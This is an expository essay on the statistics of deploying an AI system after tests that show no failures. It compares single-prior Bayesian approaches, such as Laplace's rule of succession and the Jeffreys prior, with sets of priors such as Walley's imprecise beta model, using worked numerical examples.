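# Uncertainty about an AI system's failure rate: one prior or a set of priors

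## The decision to deploy a system whose failure rate is unknown

Organisations test AI systems before deploying them, but the results rarely settle how often a system will fail in use, so someone has to decide whether to deploy it without knowing its failure rate. Statisticians, economists, philosophers and reliability engineers have argued for about a century over how to make such decisions. One school holds that a reasonable person expresses all her uncertainty about the failure rate as a single probability distribution and picks the option with the best average result. The other holds that thin evidence often supports only a range of distributions, and that a wide range can be a good reason for caution. The two schools sometimes give opposite advice based on the same test results.

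### A clean test record

Take an operator whose AI system has attempted 1,000 test tasks without a single failure. The tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one has no influence on the result of another. In use, each task would earn 1 unit of value and each failure would cost 800. Leaving the system switched off earns nothing. If the system fails on a share p of its tasks, the average return per task is

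1 − 800p

which is positive when p is below 1 in 800, or 0.00125. A system that fails once in 2,000 tasks earns 0.6 units per task on average. One that fails once in 500 loses 0.6.

Completing 1,000 tasks without a failure does not establish that a system's failure rate is below the break-even rate of 1 in 800. A system with failure rate p completes one task without failure with probability 1 − p, and 1,000 independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^1000. This probability is about 0.29 for a system at exactly the break-even rate. For a system that fails once in 500 tasks, it is about 0.135, so roughly one in seven such systems would complete all 1,000 tasks without a failure and then lose money.

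The failure rate p is the long-run share of tasks on which a system fails under stated conditions of use. Engineers call it the probability of failure on demand when they assess equipment that acts only when called on, such as the protection system of a nuclear plant. The conditions matter because the same software can be dependable for one group of users and fail often for another. Engineers describe them with an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the inputs a system meets in actual use. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) contrast reliability under such a profile with accuracy as machine-learning researchers usually report it, the proportion of correct answers on one fixed dataset. They limit their own method to a model that starts each task in a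 fresh session. If a model carries memory from task to task, or works through a long chain of steps with tools, the outcomes depend on one another and the formula (1 − p)^1000 no longer applies.

### Chances and degrees of belief

A failure rate is a chance, which is a property of the system in use. A degree of belief is a person's confidence, given her evidence, that a statement is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two engineers can hold different degrees of belief that p is below 0.00125, although the system has only one failure rate.

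Frequencies and degrees of belief both obey the rules of probability, so they are easy to confuse. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey set the theory of frequencies aside to study partial belief by itself, and he tied belief to action. On his account, a person who believes something to degree 1/3 would bet on it at odds of 2 to 1.

The operator does not know the system's failure rate, but she can spread her degrees of belief over the values it might have. Her prior is her probability distribution over the failure rate before she sees the test results, and her posterior is her distribution afterwards. To get the posterior, she multiplies the prior probability of each candidate rate by the probability that a system with that rate would produce the observed results, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

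Suppose for simplicity that only two failure rates are possible, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. The probability that the system passes all 1,000 tests is 0.61 at the lower rate and 0.135 at the higher. After the system passes them all, an operator who began with equal weights on the two rates puts 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.135), or about 82%, on the lower one. The posterior mean failure rate is 0.00077.

She can now calculate the expected utility of deployment. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, all things considered, and expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Here it is 1 − 800 × 0.00077, or about 0.38 per task, so she deploys. If she fears large losses more than in proportion to their size, the figure of 800 should already include that.

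A colleague who started out more suspicious of the system would reach a different answer from the same tests.

| Prior weight on 1 in 2,000 | Posterior weight on 1 in 2,000 | Average failure rate | Expected utility per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.00077 | +0.38 |
| 10% | 33% | 0.00150 | −0.20 |

Neither of them miscalculated. The 1,000 tests multiplied both people's odds in favour of the lower rate by about 4.5, but the colleague needed a larger factor to justify deploying. Someone should deploy only if their prior probability of the lower rate was above about 18%. The decision therefore depends on a prior that the tests do not justify.

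The posterior affects the expected utility only through its average. An operator certain that the rate is 0.00077 would therefore value deployment the same as the operator in the upper row, who thinks the rate is either well below or well above that. Much of the dispute between the two schools is about whether these two operators should value deployment equally.

### Risk and ambiguity

Operators can plan around a known failure rate, even a fairly bad one. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, gives the example of a champagne producer. A nearly constant share of the bottles bursts, so the producer treats breakage as an ordinary cost and passes it on to the customer. An operator who knew that her system failed once in 2,000 tasks could do the same. Over a million tasks she would see 500 failures, give or take a few dozen, and finish about 600,000 units ahead. If she knows only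 that the rate is either 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 500, running more tasks does not average out this uncertainty, because every task shares the same unknown rate. After a million tasks she will be either about 600,000 units ahead or about 600,000 behind.

Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know, from calculation or past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. He sorted probability judgements into three kinds: calculated chances, as with a perfect die; statistical ones, as with fires in buildings; and estimates, as when a manufacturer decides whether to enlarge his works without an adequate set of earlier cases to count. He allowed for every gradation between fire insurance and the unique business decision. A newly tested AI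 system seems to fall between these two, because anyone can count the 1,000 test tasks but must judge how closely they resemble the work ahead.

Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is famous, but it is less clear how he thought a person should act under uncertainty. He wrote that in a single, isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. A man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls, but not how many of each, would have to bet as if the chances were even. Yet Knight also argued that people form an estimate and then separately judge how good it is, and that their actions depend as much on their confidence in the estimate as on how favourable it is.

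In the same year, the economist John Maynard Keynes made a related distinction between the balance of the evidence and its amount, in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his treatise on probability (Keynes, 1921). New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds what he called weight. One failure in 1,000 tasks and ten failures in 10,000 suggest the same failure rate, but the longer record has more weight. Keynes admitted that after much consideration he was still unsure how important the idea was.

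On Ramsey's approach, the distinction between risk and uncertainty might not matter for decisions. If a person's bets are orderly enough, an observer can infer her degree of belief in any event, including events for which no statistics exist. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage developed this idea into a full theory, with a set of axioms for rational preference. Anyone who satisfies them acts as though she had one probability distribution and maximised expected utility, so she treats every uncertainty as a risk.

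Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that some uncertainties do not fit this treatment. He described choices between bets on urns in which many thoughtful people broke Savage's axioms and, after reflection, still wanted to break them. They also did not behave as Knight had said they would have to. Ellsberg thought they were responding to a quality of their information that he called ambiguity, which depends on the information's "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity'". He placed ambiguity between risk and complete ignorance. Someone facing ambiguity knows enough to rule out many probability distributions but too little to settle on one of the rest, which Ellsberg called the "reasonable" distributions.

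Risk now commonly means uncertainty about an outcome whose chances are known, while ambiguity means uncertainty about the chances themselves, because the evidence does not determine them. Knight used "uncertainty" for roughly what is now called ambiguity. The operator with 1,000 clean tests faces both risk and ambiguity. She does not know the system's failure rate, and even if she did, she could not tell which tasks it would fail.

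### Why the failure rate stays unknown

The most obvious reason is that she has run too few tests, and more testing would fix that. If the system went on to complete 3,000 tasks without a failure, a failure rate of 1 in 500 would be very hard to believe, since a system that bad would complete such a run only about once in 400 attempts. Even a system with a break-even failure rate would do so only about 2% of the time.

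More tests of the same kind help much less when the tests don't match actual use. Suppose that 1% of the tasks in deployment belong to a type that the test set left out, and that the system fails on one in five of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, well above break-even. If it never fails on anything else, the operator could run a million tasks from the original test set without seeing a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make a similar criticism of standard benchmarks, which were built mainly to compare and rank models and whose implicit mix of tasks may be far from what users ask for. The remedy is to learn about the operational profile and draw tests from it.

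People may also disagree about what counts as a failure, because failure is relative to a specification, and the specification for a language model is often open to dispute. If two reviewers read the same 1,000 outputs, one might find no failures and the other, applying a stricter standard, might find three. Taken at face value, the stricter count gives a failure rate of 0.003 and a loss of 1.4 units per task. Another 10,000 outputs would give each reviewer a more precise estimate, but they would still be estimating different quantities. The payoffs also have to match the definition of failure, since the extra failures under the stricter standard may be minor ones that each cause a loss of far less than 800 units.

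Ellsberg thought that if all the information came as samples, ambiguity might fall as the sample grew. But he noted that it can remain high even when information is plentiful, if people doubt the information's relevance or reliability, or if opinions and evidence conflict. A long test record can leave doubt about relevance. In the formula (1 − p)^1000, p is the failure rate on the test mix, under the testers' definition of failure. To draw conclusions about deployment, the operator also needs a belief about how that rate relates to the rate there, and the test record gives her little help in forming one.

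### Representing the uncertainty and choosing under it

On the single-prior view, the operator should represent her beliefs about the failure rate with one probability distribution, however thin her evidence. If she has doubts about the test mix or the definition of failure, she assigns probabilities to those unknowns too. She can represent knowing little by using a very spread-out distribution. After the tests, she updates the distribution and averages over it to get one expected utility for deployment, such as the +0.38 in the example. Two people with different priors may disagree, but each has a definite answer.

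The alternative is to represent the operator's opinion by a set of priors containing every distribution she does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of the set as a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion and together represent one person's beliefs. The operator updates each prior in the set as before. If she can defend a range of 10% to 50% for the prior weight on the lower failure rate, but no narrower range, then her posterior weight runs from 33% to 82%, and the expected utility of deployment runs from −0.20 to +0.38. The set is meant to describe an opinion that is itself unsettled, which the encyclopedia distinguishes from poor access to one's own opinions. Those who favour sets hold that even an ideal reasoner could be left with a range if the evidence were poor enough.

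When the range straddles zero, the operator still needs a rule for deciding whether to deploy. How to represent uncertainty and how to choose under it are separate questions, and people arguing about AI deployment can easily confuse them. An operator can be cautious without a set of priors. In the example, the one who began with equal weights still gives an 18% probability to the loss-making failure rate, and she might refuse to deploy until that figure fell below 5%, although she would then have to give up expected utility as her rule. An operator who accepts that the evidence supports only a set of priors can still reject every rule that penalises a wide set, and she could even deploy whenever at least one prior in the set favours it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction in discussing Ellsberg's bets. A set of probabilities can describe the ambiguity in the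 bets, but explaining why someone prefers the unambiguous one also requires a theory of decision.

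## Single priors meant to express ignorance

The operator and her suspicious colleague drew opposite conclusions from the same 1,000 tests because they started from different priors. An old proposal for settling such disagreements is for both to start from a prior that expresses no opinion. But statisticians have proposed several such priors, and when there are no failures in testing, the choice between them can decide whether the operator deploys.

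### The rule of succession

The earlier example allowed only two failure rates, but p could be any number between 0 and 1. The simplest way to favour none of these values is to use the uniform prior, which gives the same probability to intervals of equal length. For example, a rate between 0.1 and 0.2 is as probable as one between 0.8 and 0.9.

The update works as before. The uniform prior has the same height everywhere, so the posterior takes the shape of (1 − p)^n, the probability of n clean tests. The area under that curve is 1/(n + 1), so the operator multiplies by n + 1 to get a proper probability distribution. The average of p under that distribution is

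1/(n + 2)

which is 1/1002, or just under 0.001, after 1,000 clean tests. With a failure cost of 800, deployment is then worth about +0.20 per task, so she deploys.

This is the rule of succession. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made it famous in its positive form: if something has happened n times in a row, it happens again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* suggests remembering the rule as adding one virtual success and one virtual failure to the real counts. The operator reasons as if she had run 1,002 tests and seen one failure.

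She can also work out the chance of a longer clean run. Averaging (1 − p)^m over the posterior gives

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

for m further tasks without a failure. For another 1,000 tasks this is 1001/2001, or about one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same figure for software that runs continuously: after any period without failure, it has a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again. For a million further tasks the operator's figure drops to about 0.1%. The philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out in 1918 that the rule almost never supports a claim that something will always happen. According to Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, his contemporaries saw this as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability.

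Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1, and people have mocked him for it ever since. But as Zabell notes, Laplace immediately added that the odds were incomparably greater for anyone who understood what governs days and seasons. He meant the rule for someone who knew only the count. An operator who knows who built her system and how earlier versions performed knows more than that.

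### A bound that needs no prior

A classical statistician would use no prior and would ask how high the failure rate p could be before 1,000 tests without a failure became surprising. The probability of no failures in n tests, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when p equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound of 0.003 here. The 95% means that the method produces a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this system's rate is below 0.003, although an operator with a uniform prior would put that probability at almost exactly 95%.

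The bound does not determine which value of p she should use in 1 − 800p. The bound itself gives −1.4 per task, while the observed failure frequency, zero, gives +1. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that using a pessimistic error rate for a test can make a patient's risk look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 baby in 250,000. If Smith used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, the probability that Casey was ill was below 2%. If he used the average rate from a prior based on medical advice, it was 5.3%.

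Combining bounds also compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose a job passes through three AI systems, each with no failures in 1,000 tests. Adding the three bounds gives 0.009, but under independent uniform priors the probability that the combined failure rate is at least 0.009 is only about 0.6%.

### Three priors and one test record

The British scientist Harold Jeffreys proposed an alternative to the uniform prior. Its height is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. After n clean tests, it gives an average failure rate of 0.5/(n + 1). An engineer who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the failure rate might prefer a log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every factor of ten, so that a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is as probable as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.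 This prior needs a lower limit, which is one in a million in the table.

| Prior | Probability of a rate below 1 in 1,000, before testing | Average failure rate after 1,000 clean tests | Chance of 1,000 more clean tasks | Expected utility per task if a failure costs 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 0.00100 | 50% | −0.50 |
| Jeffreys | 2% | 0.00050 | 71% | +0.25 |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 0.00016 | 89% | +0.76 |

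With a failure cost of 800, the operator deploys under all three priors. At 1,500, she holds back if she started from the uniform prior and deploys if she started from either of the others, though in each case she meant to express no opinion.

The uniform prior implies a strong opinion that very low failure rates are unlikely. Before testing, an operator who holds it expects the system to fail on half its tasks, and she should regard 999 to 1 as fair odds against a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. She also gives a clean record in 1,000 tests a probability of only 1 in 1,001. Few people would pay for 1,000 tests of a system they thought that bad. Under the log-uniform prior, the clean record had a probability of 46%. This higher probability does not by itself favour the log-uniform prior, because a prior that was certain the system never fails would have given the record a probability of 100%.

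Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a medical example. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give before a scan. They tried a family of symmetric priors that included the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior, and priors even more concentrated near 0 and 1. The upper 95% limit on the reaction rate ranged from 1.8% down to values arbitrarily close to zero. Seeing no reactions eliminates the part of such a prior near 1 and leaves the part near 0, so priors more concentrated at the ends produce more optimistic posteriors.

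Some priors put a lump of probability on a failure rate of exactly zero. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends lumps at 0 and 1 because some processes are deterministic. If an operator gives only a 1% probability to her system never failing, and spreads the other 99% uniformly over the possible failure rates, then 1,000 tests without a failure would make her about 91% sure that it never fails.

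### The principle of indifference

The usual argument for the uniform prior is the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them equal probabilities. This works well enough for a short list of possibilities, such as the faces of a die. For a continuous quantity, the resulting probabilities depend on which quantity they choose to be indifferent about.

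The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem with a factory that makes cubes with edges up to 2 centimetres long. The statistician William Briggs retells the example in *All Of The Supposed Paradoxes About The Principle Of Indifference Are Bogus*. Indifference about the edge length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has an edge of at most 1 centimetre. But the faces of such a cube have an area of at most 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, so indifference about the area gives 1/4. Its volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8, so indifference about the volume gives 1/8.

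Joseph Bertrand raised the same problem in the nineteenth century with a chord drawn at random across a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if its endpoints are uniformly distributed around the circumference, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is uniformly distributed, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniformly distributed over the disc. All three methods draw a chord "at random", so the phrase is not enough to determine the probability. Scientists face the same problem when they choose inputs for computer models. The book chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley, 2019) gives the example of the speed at which ice falls through a cloud and the time it stays there. If a modeller gives one of these a uniform distribution, the other cannot also be uniform.

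A failure rate has the same problem. Instead of p, the operator might think about the chance that the system completes 100 tasks without a failure, which is (1 − p)^100. If she is indifferent about that chance, she gives a 50% probability that it is above 50%. If she is indifferent about p, she gives only a 0.7% probability that it is above 50%, and she is more than 95% sure that the system has less than a 1% chance of completing all 100 tasks.

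The quantity she chooses to be indifferent about can change her decision. If she starts out indifferent about the chance of N clean tasks in a row, her average failure rate after n clean tests is 1/(n + N + 1). With N = 1 this is the rule of succession. With N = 100 it is 0.00091, which is hardly different. But if the system will handle 1,000 tasks a day and she is indifferent about the chance of a clean day, then N is 1,000, the average is 1/2001, and she deploys at a failure cost of 1,500. Switching from tasks to days has the same effect on her average as adding 999 clean tests to the data.

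Jeffreys designed a recipe that produces equivalent priors whether someone describes the system by p, by the odds of failure or by the chance of a clean day. This consistency is an advantage, but the recipe depends on the plan for testing. A tester who plans to stop at the third failure gets a different prior from one who plans a fixed number of tests, even though the plan does not affect how good the system is. Consistency also does not make the prior neutral, because an operator who adopts the one for a fixed number of tests is 98% sure before testing that the failure rate is above 1 in 1,000.

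Another response is to restrict the principle. Zabell describes a nineteenth-century version, the principle of cogent reason, under which possibilities are equally probable when a person has knowledge about them and that knowledge is symmetrical. Someone who has examined a die knows that its faces are alike. The operator has no comparable knowledge about intervals of failure rates. Keynes showed that the unrestricted principle leads to absurdity by asking whether every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true for people who know no Arabic. Zabell concludes that the only satisfactory formulation is that possibilities are equally probable when we judge them to be so. This seems to apply to the uniform prior too, so an operator who uses it is making a judgement about her system that she ought to be able to defend.

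### Savage's case for a single prior

Ignorance does not determine a single prior, but the operator may still have other reasons to use one. The main theoretical argument for a single prior is Savage's, which does not rely on the principle of indifference. He started from preferences between acts, where an act has an outcome for each way the world might be. Deploying the system is an act, and so is betting on whether it will fail tomorrow.

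Pawitan and Lee (2021) go through Savage's seven axioms in *On rereading Savage*. The operator must be able to rank any two acts, and her ranking must be transitive. When she compares two acts, she must ignore the circumstances in which both give the same result (the sure-thing principle). Her ranking of outcomes must not depend on which state of the world produced them. If she would rather bet on one event than another for a small prize, she must have the same preference for a large prize. She must prefer at least one outcome to another. The two remaining axioms are more technical. One rules out sudden jumps in preference when an act changes in a sufficiently small set of circumstances, and the other extends the theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

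Savage proved that a person satisfies these axioms exactly when she maximises expected utility with one probability distribution and a bounded utility function. She need not be aware of either, but her bets would reveal her probabilities. Suppose she can choose between a prize if the system completes its next 1,000 tasks without a failure and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is black. If she has no preference when the urn holds 71 black balls, her probability for the clean run is 0.71, the same as that of an operator who started from the Jeffreys prior. If she has no preference at 50 black balls, her probability is 0.50, the same as that of an operator who started from the uniform prior.

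Both of these people satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The axioms require her to have some prior but do not determine which, and Pawitan and Lee point out that Savage's account of updating does not cover where the prior comes from. So his theorem does not support a default prior over any other. If anything, it is a reason for her to work out what she actually believes.

### Using what the operator knows

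Winkler and colleagues recommend this approach. In the contrast-agent example, doctors knew that the old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The authors imagined a doctor who expected the new agent to be about as safe and was 95% sure that its rate was no more than five times the old one. After 167 patients without a reaction, her average estimate of the rate was 0.022%, with an upper 95% limit of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. When the authors kept the same prior average and varied how firmly the doctor held it, her upper limit changed considerably but never exceeded 0.4%.

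Engineers have similar information about machines and software. In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) conclude that data from similar equipment often lead to more accurate posteriors than default priors do. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) derived formulas for software that combine results from tests that found no failures with prior assumptions and information about the inputs.

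But using real information does not always settle the decision. Suppose that earlier versions of the operator's system failed on average once in 1,000 tasks, and she takes this as her prior average. She still has to decide how much that history counts, compared with tests of the new version. If she gives it the weight of s tests, using the standard family of beta distributions, her average failure rate after the 1,000 clean tests is

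0.001 × s/(s + 1000)

With s = 100 this is about 0.00009, and with s = 10,000 it is about 0.0009. At a failure cost of 1,500, she should deploy if s is below 2,000 and not deploy if it is above. Her decision depends on how similar the new version is to the old ones, and she may have little evidence about that. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was a serious problem for software, because engineers had no convincing measure of similarity between two programs. A developer's good reputation does not help much either. If a development method has met its reliability target eight times out of eight, the rule of succession still gives a 10% chance that it will miss the target next time.

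The statistician Wesley Eddings had a more basic objection to the default priors. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002), he called it dubious to represent ignorance by a probability distribution at all, and proposed that researchers report how well each possible rate fits the data. He agreed, however, that decisions call for realistic priors. Winkler replied that decisions usually have to be made, so experimenters should commit to a prior and then show how other reasonable priors would change the posterior and the decision. This is sensible advice, but in the operator's case reasonable priors lead to opposite decisions, so she would have to rely on her own prior, which she may not trust much.

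### Whether more data would settle it

Defenders of single priors also argue that the choice of prior stops mattering once enough data arrive, which statisticians describe as the prior "washing out". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought objectivity was nothing more than this process, in which people begin with different opinions and eventually come to agree as evidence accumulates.

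A single prior would work very well if the operator had seen ten failures in 10,000 tests. Her expected failure rate would be 0.00110 under the uniform prior, 0.00105 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.00100 under the log-uniform prior. The uniform prior in effect adds one failure to her count and the Jeffreys prior adds half a failure, which makes little difference when there are ten real failures. A clean record is a much harder case because the added failures are then the whole count. Her expected failure rate under the uniform prior is therefore about twice the rate under the Jeffreys prior, whether she has run 1,000 clean tests or a million.

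*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* is optimistic in claiming that its proposed prior and Laplace's rule give the same answer beyond 1,000 observations. Success rates can easily look the same under different priors. The three priors in the table imply success rates of 99.90%, 99.95% and 99.98%, which most people would call the same. But the operator has to deal with the failures, and the highest of the corresponding failure rates is six times the lowest.

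With enough tests, all three priors lead to the same choice in any one decision. At a failure cost of 1,500, an operator with the log-uniform prior would deploy after fewer than 200 clean tests, one with the Jeffreys prior after 750, and one with the uniform prior after about 1,500. After 1,000 clean tests, another 500 would therefore end the disagreement. A single failure in the first 1,000 would also have ended it, because the operator would then hold back under all three priors. But the number of tests needed grows with the cost of failure. If a failure costs as much as a million successful tasks earn, the operator needs about a million clean tests under the uniform prior and about half a million under the Jeffreys prior. If she can run only 1,000, she must rely mostly on her prior. In an extreme example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants to be able to expect a million hours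 before the next failure, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially hold that expectation before testing begins.

Washing-out, in which accumulating data outweigh the prior, helps most when failures are common or do little harm. An operator whose system fails rarely but with seriously harmful results may have to decide long before her tests outweigh her prior.

Savage's first axiom requires the operator to rank deploying against holding back even then. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks this is too much to ask. He distinguishes being indifferent between two options, which means judging them equally good, from being undecided, which means not having judged how they compare. If the operator were indifferent about deployment, an extra 0.01 units per task would be enough to make her deploy. If she is undecided because she cannot say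 whether the old versions' record should count for 1,000 tests or 5,000, the same bonus may leave her undecided. Kaplan argues that a precise probability would not give evidence like this its due, even if people were capable of having one for everything.

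## Sets of priors and how they learn from tests

An operator who is unsure whether the old versions' record should count for 1,000 tests or 5,000 can keep one prior for every strength in that range and update them all on the 1,000 clean tests. Each prior starts with an average failure rate of 0.001. After the tests, the weakest gives an average of 0.0005 and the strongest 0.00083. If a failure means a loss of 1,500, deployment is worth between −0.25 and +0.25 per task. Using the whole set lets her describe her opinion without claiming more than she knows, but she still needs a rule for deciding whether to deploy.

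### Lower and upper probabilities

Philosophers often call a set of priors a credal set, and the wider field is called imprecise probability. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For the operator, the lower probability that the system completes its next 1,000 tasks without a failure is 46%, and the upper probability is 67%. Her probability of at least one failure therefore runs from 33% to 54%, since the prior that gives the highest probability to no failures gives the lowest to at least one.

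When new test results arrive, she drops any prior that gave them a probability of zero and updates each of the others separately. Priors that predicted the results well get no extra weight. A prior that gave the results a very low probability stays in the set, once updated, alongside one that gave them a high probability.

The interval for an event leaves out part of what the set contains. The operator's probability that the system completes 2,000 more tasks without a failure runs from 24% to 50%, which overlaps with the range for 1,000 tasks. Every member of the set assigns the shorter run a higher probability, so the operator considers it more likely, but the two intervals alone don't show this. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes the usual convention that a person is definitely more confident in one statement than in another only if every member of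 her set assigns the first a higher probability.

### Committees and prices

People who use sets of priors disagree about what a set represents. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that one person can be in conflict in the same way as a group, and that neither should hide the conflict by averaging. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two engineers both believe that two systems fail independently. One gives each system a 1/3 chance of failing this month, and the other gives each a 2/3 chance. If their manager averages the two opinions, each system has a 1/2 chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 5/18, the average of the engineers' figures of 1/9 and 4/9. If the failures were independent, that chance would be 1/4. The manager therefore treats one system's failure as evidence about the other, which neither engineer does.

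Van Fraassen and the philosopher James M. Joyce also represent one person's opinion with a set of priors. In Joyce's version of the committee reading, which he credits to the philosopher Adam Elga, the committee has a member for every prior that fits the evidence. Each member has a definite opinion that goes beyond the evidence, but the committee is committed only to what all its members accept.

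In his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, the statistician Peter Walley started from bets, treating lower and upper probabilities as prices. Suppose a ticket pays 1 unit if the system completes its next 1,000 tasks without a failure. The operator would buy it for anything up to 0.46 and sell it for anything above 0.67. Between those prices she would do neither. An operator with a single prior has the same price for buying and selling, so she would take at least one side of the bet at any price.

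The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that a gap between the prices reveals little about belief, since a person might refuse all but very favourable odds because she is careful with money. This is a fair point about how people actually bet, but a single price can also reveal little about belief. If the operator has to name one price and says 0.55, she may have had no reason to prefer 0.55 to 0.60.

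The two readings give the same numbers for most calculations, but they differ over whether a set should include averages of its members. Adding averages never changes a buying or selling price, so it makes no difference on Walley's reading. It can matter on the committee reading, because the average of the two engineers' priors would contradict what both engineers believe about independence. This made Levi's own position awkward, since he also required sets to include such averages.

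Many statisticians use sets of priors without adopting either reading. In robust Bayesian analysis, they repeat a calculation for every prior in some reasonable class and report the range of answers. They may think that one of these priors is right but that they cannot tell which. This method is close to Winkler's advice to show how other reasonable priors would change a decision, except that it covers a whole class of priors instead of a few examples.

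### The imprecise beta model

The operator's set of priors relied on a record of earlier versions. Someone without such a record needs a set that constrains the failure rate very little but still lets them learn from tests. The best-known set of this kind is Walley's imprecise beta model.

A beta prior has a mean t, which is the expected failure rate before testing, and a strength s, which says how many tests the prior counts for. Its height at failure rate p is proportional to

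p^(st − 1) × (1 − p)^(s(1 − t) − 1)

The probability of a particular sequence of n results with k failures is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying the two only changes the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution, now with strength n + s and mean

(k + st)/(n + s)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the observed failure frequency k/n and the prior mean t, with weights n and s. The uniform prior is the beta prior with s = 2 and t = 1/2, and the Jeffreys prior has s = 1 and t = 1/2.

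The imprecise beta model fixes s and includes every prior mean between 0 and 1. Before any tests, the expected failure rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. After k failures in n tests, it runs from

k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s)

The operator would get the lower end by adding s imaginary successes to the record, and the upper end by adding s imaginary failures.

| Test results | Expected failure rate, s = 1 | Expected failure rate, s = 2 |
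|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 tests, no failures | 0 to 0.091 | 0 to 0.167 |
| 1,000 tests, no failures | 0 to 0.0010 | 0 to 0.0020 |
| 1,000 tests, 1 failure | 0.0010 to 0.0020 | 0.0010 to 0.0030 |
| 10,000 tests, 10 failures | 0.0010 to 0.0011 | 0.0010 to 0.0012 |

The last two sets of results have the same observed frequency, 1 in 1,000, but the interval is ten times narrower for the longer record. A single number would not show this difference, which is roughly what Keynes meant by weight.

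The lower end stays at zero after any number of tests without a failure. The set always includes priors under which the system almost certainly never fails, and a clean record is no evidence against them. Troffaes and Coolen's *On the use of the imprecise Dirichlet model with fault trees* notes that reliability engineers often care mainly about the worst case, and so about the upper end. The operator also gets nearly all the information from the upper end.

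Walley later extended the model to more than two outcomes. *Inferences from Multinomial Data* uses a closed bag of marbles, whose colours nobody knows in advance, as its standard example. Walley wanted conclusions about red marbles not to depend on how finely someone divides up the other colours. Similarly, suppose the operator's log sheet has one box for success and five for different types of failure, and she adopts a uniform prior over the possible mixes of all six. After 1,000 clean tests, her expected failure rate is 5/1006, or about 0.005. If the sheet had only one box for failures, it would be about 0.001. In Walley's model, the expected failure rate ranges from 0 to s/(n + s) in both cases, so it doesn't depend on how many boxes the sheet has for failures.

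### Choosing the strength

The strength s controls how fast the interval for the next task narrows as tests accumulate. Its width after n tests is s/(n + s), so it takes s tests to halve the initial width of 1. If s is very small, the interval narrows too fast. With s = 0.001, a single clean test would lower the upper expected failure rate to 1/1001, which would take 1,000 clean tests with s = 1. If s is very large, thousands of tests barely change the upper expected failure rate.

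Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2. Bernard (2006) describes this choice as a compromise in his lecture slides, *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. The set of priors should be large enough to cover the answers that the usual default priors and classical methods give, but not so large that its conclusions are too weak to use. For a system that either fails or succeeds, s = 1 covers the Jeffreys prior, and s = 2 also covers the uniform prior.

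Another argument for s = 1 is that its cautious end matches classical statistics. After 1,000 clean tests, the most pessimistic prior in the set, once updated, puts 95% of its probability on failure rates below 0.003, the same bound as the rule of three. The upper probability that the failure rate is above the break-even rate of 1 in 800 is 29%, which is also the chance that a system exactly at break-even would pass all the tests. With s = 1, the upper probability of a failure after a clean record also doesn't depend on whether she counts tasks or days. After one clean day of 1,000 tasks, the upper probability of a failure on the next day is 1/2 either way. With s = 2, it is 3/4 if she counts tasks and 2/3 if she counts days.

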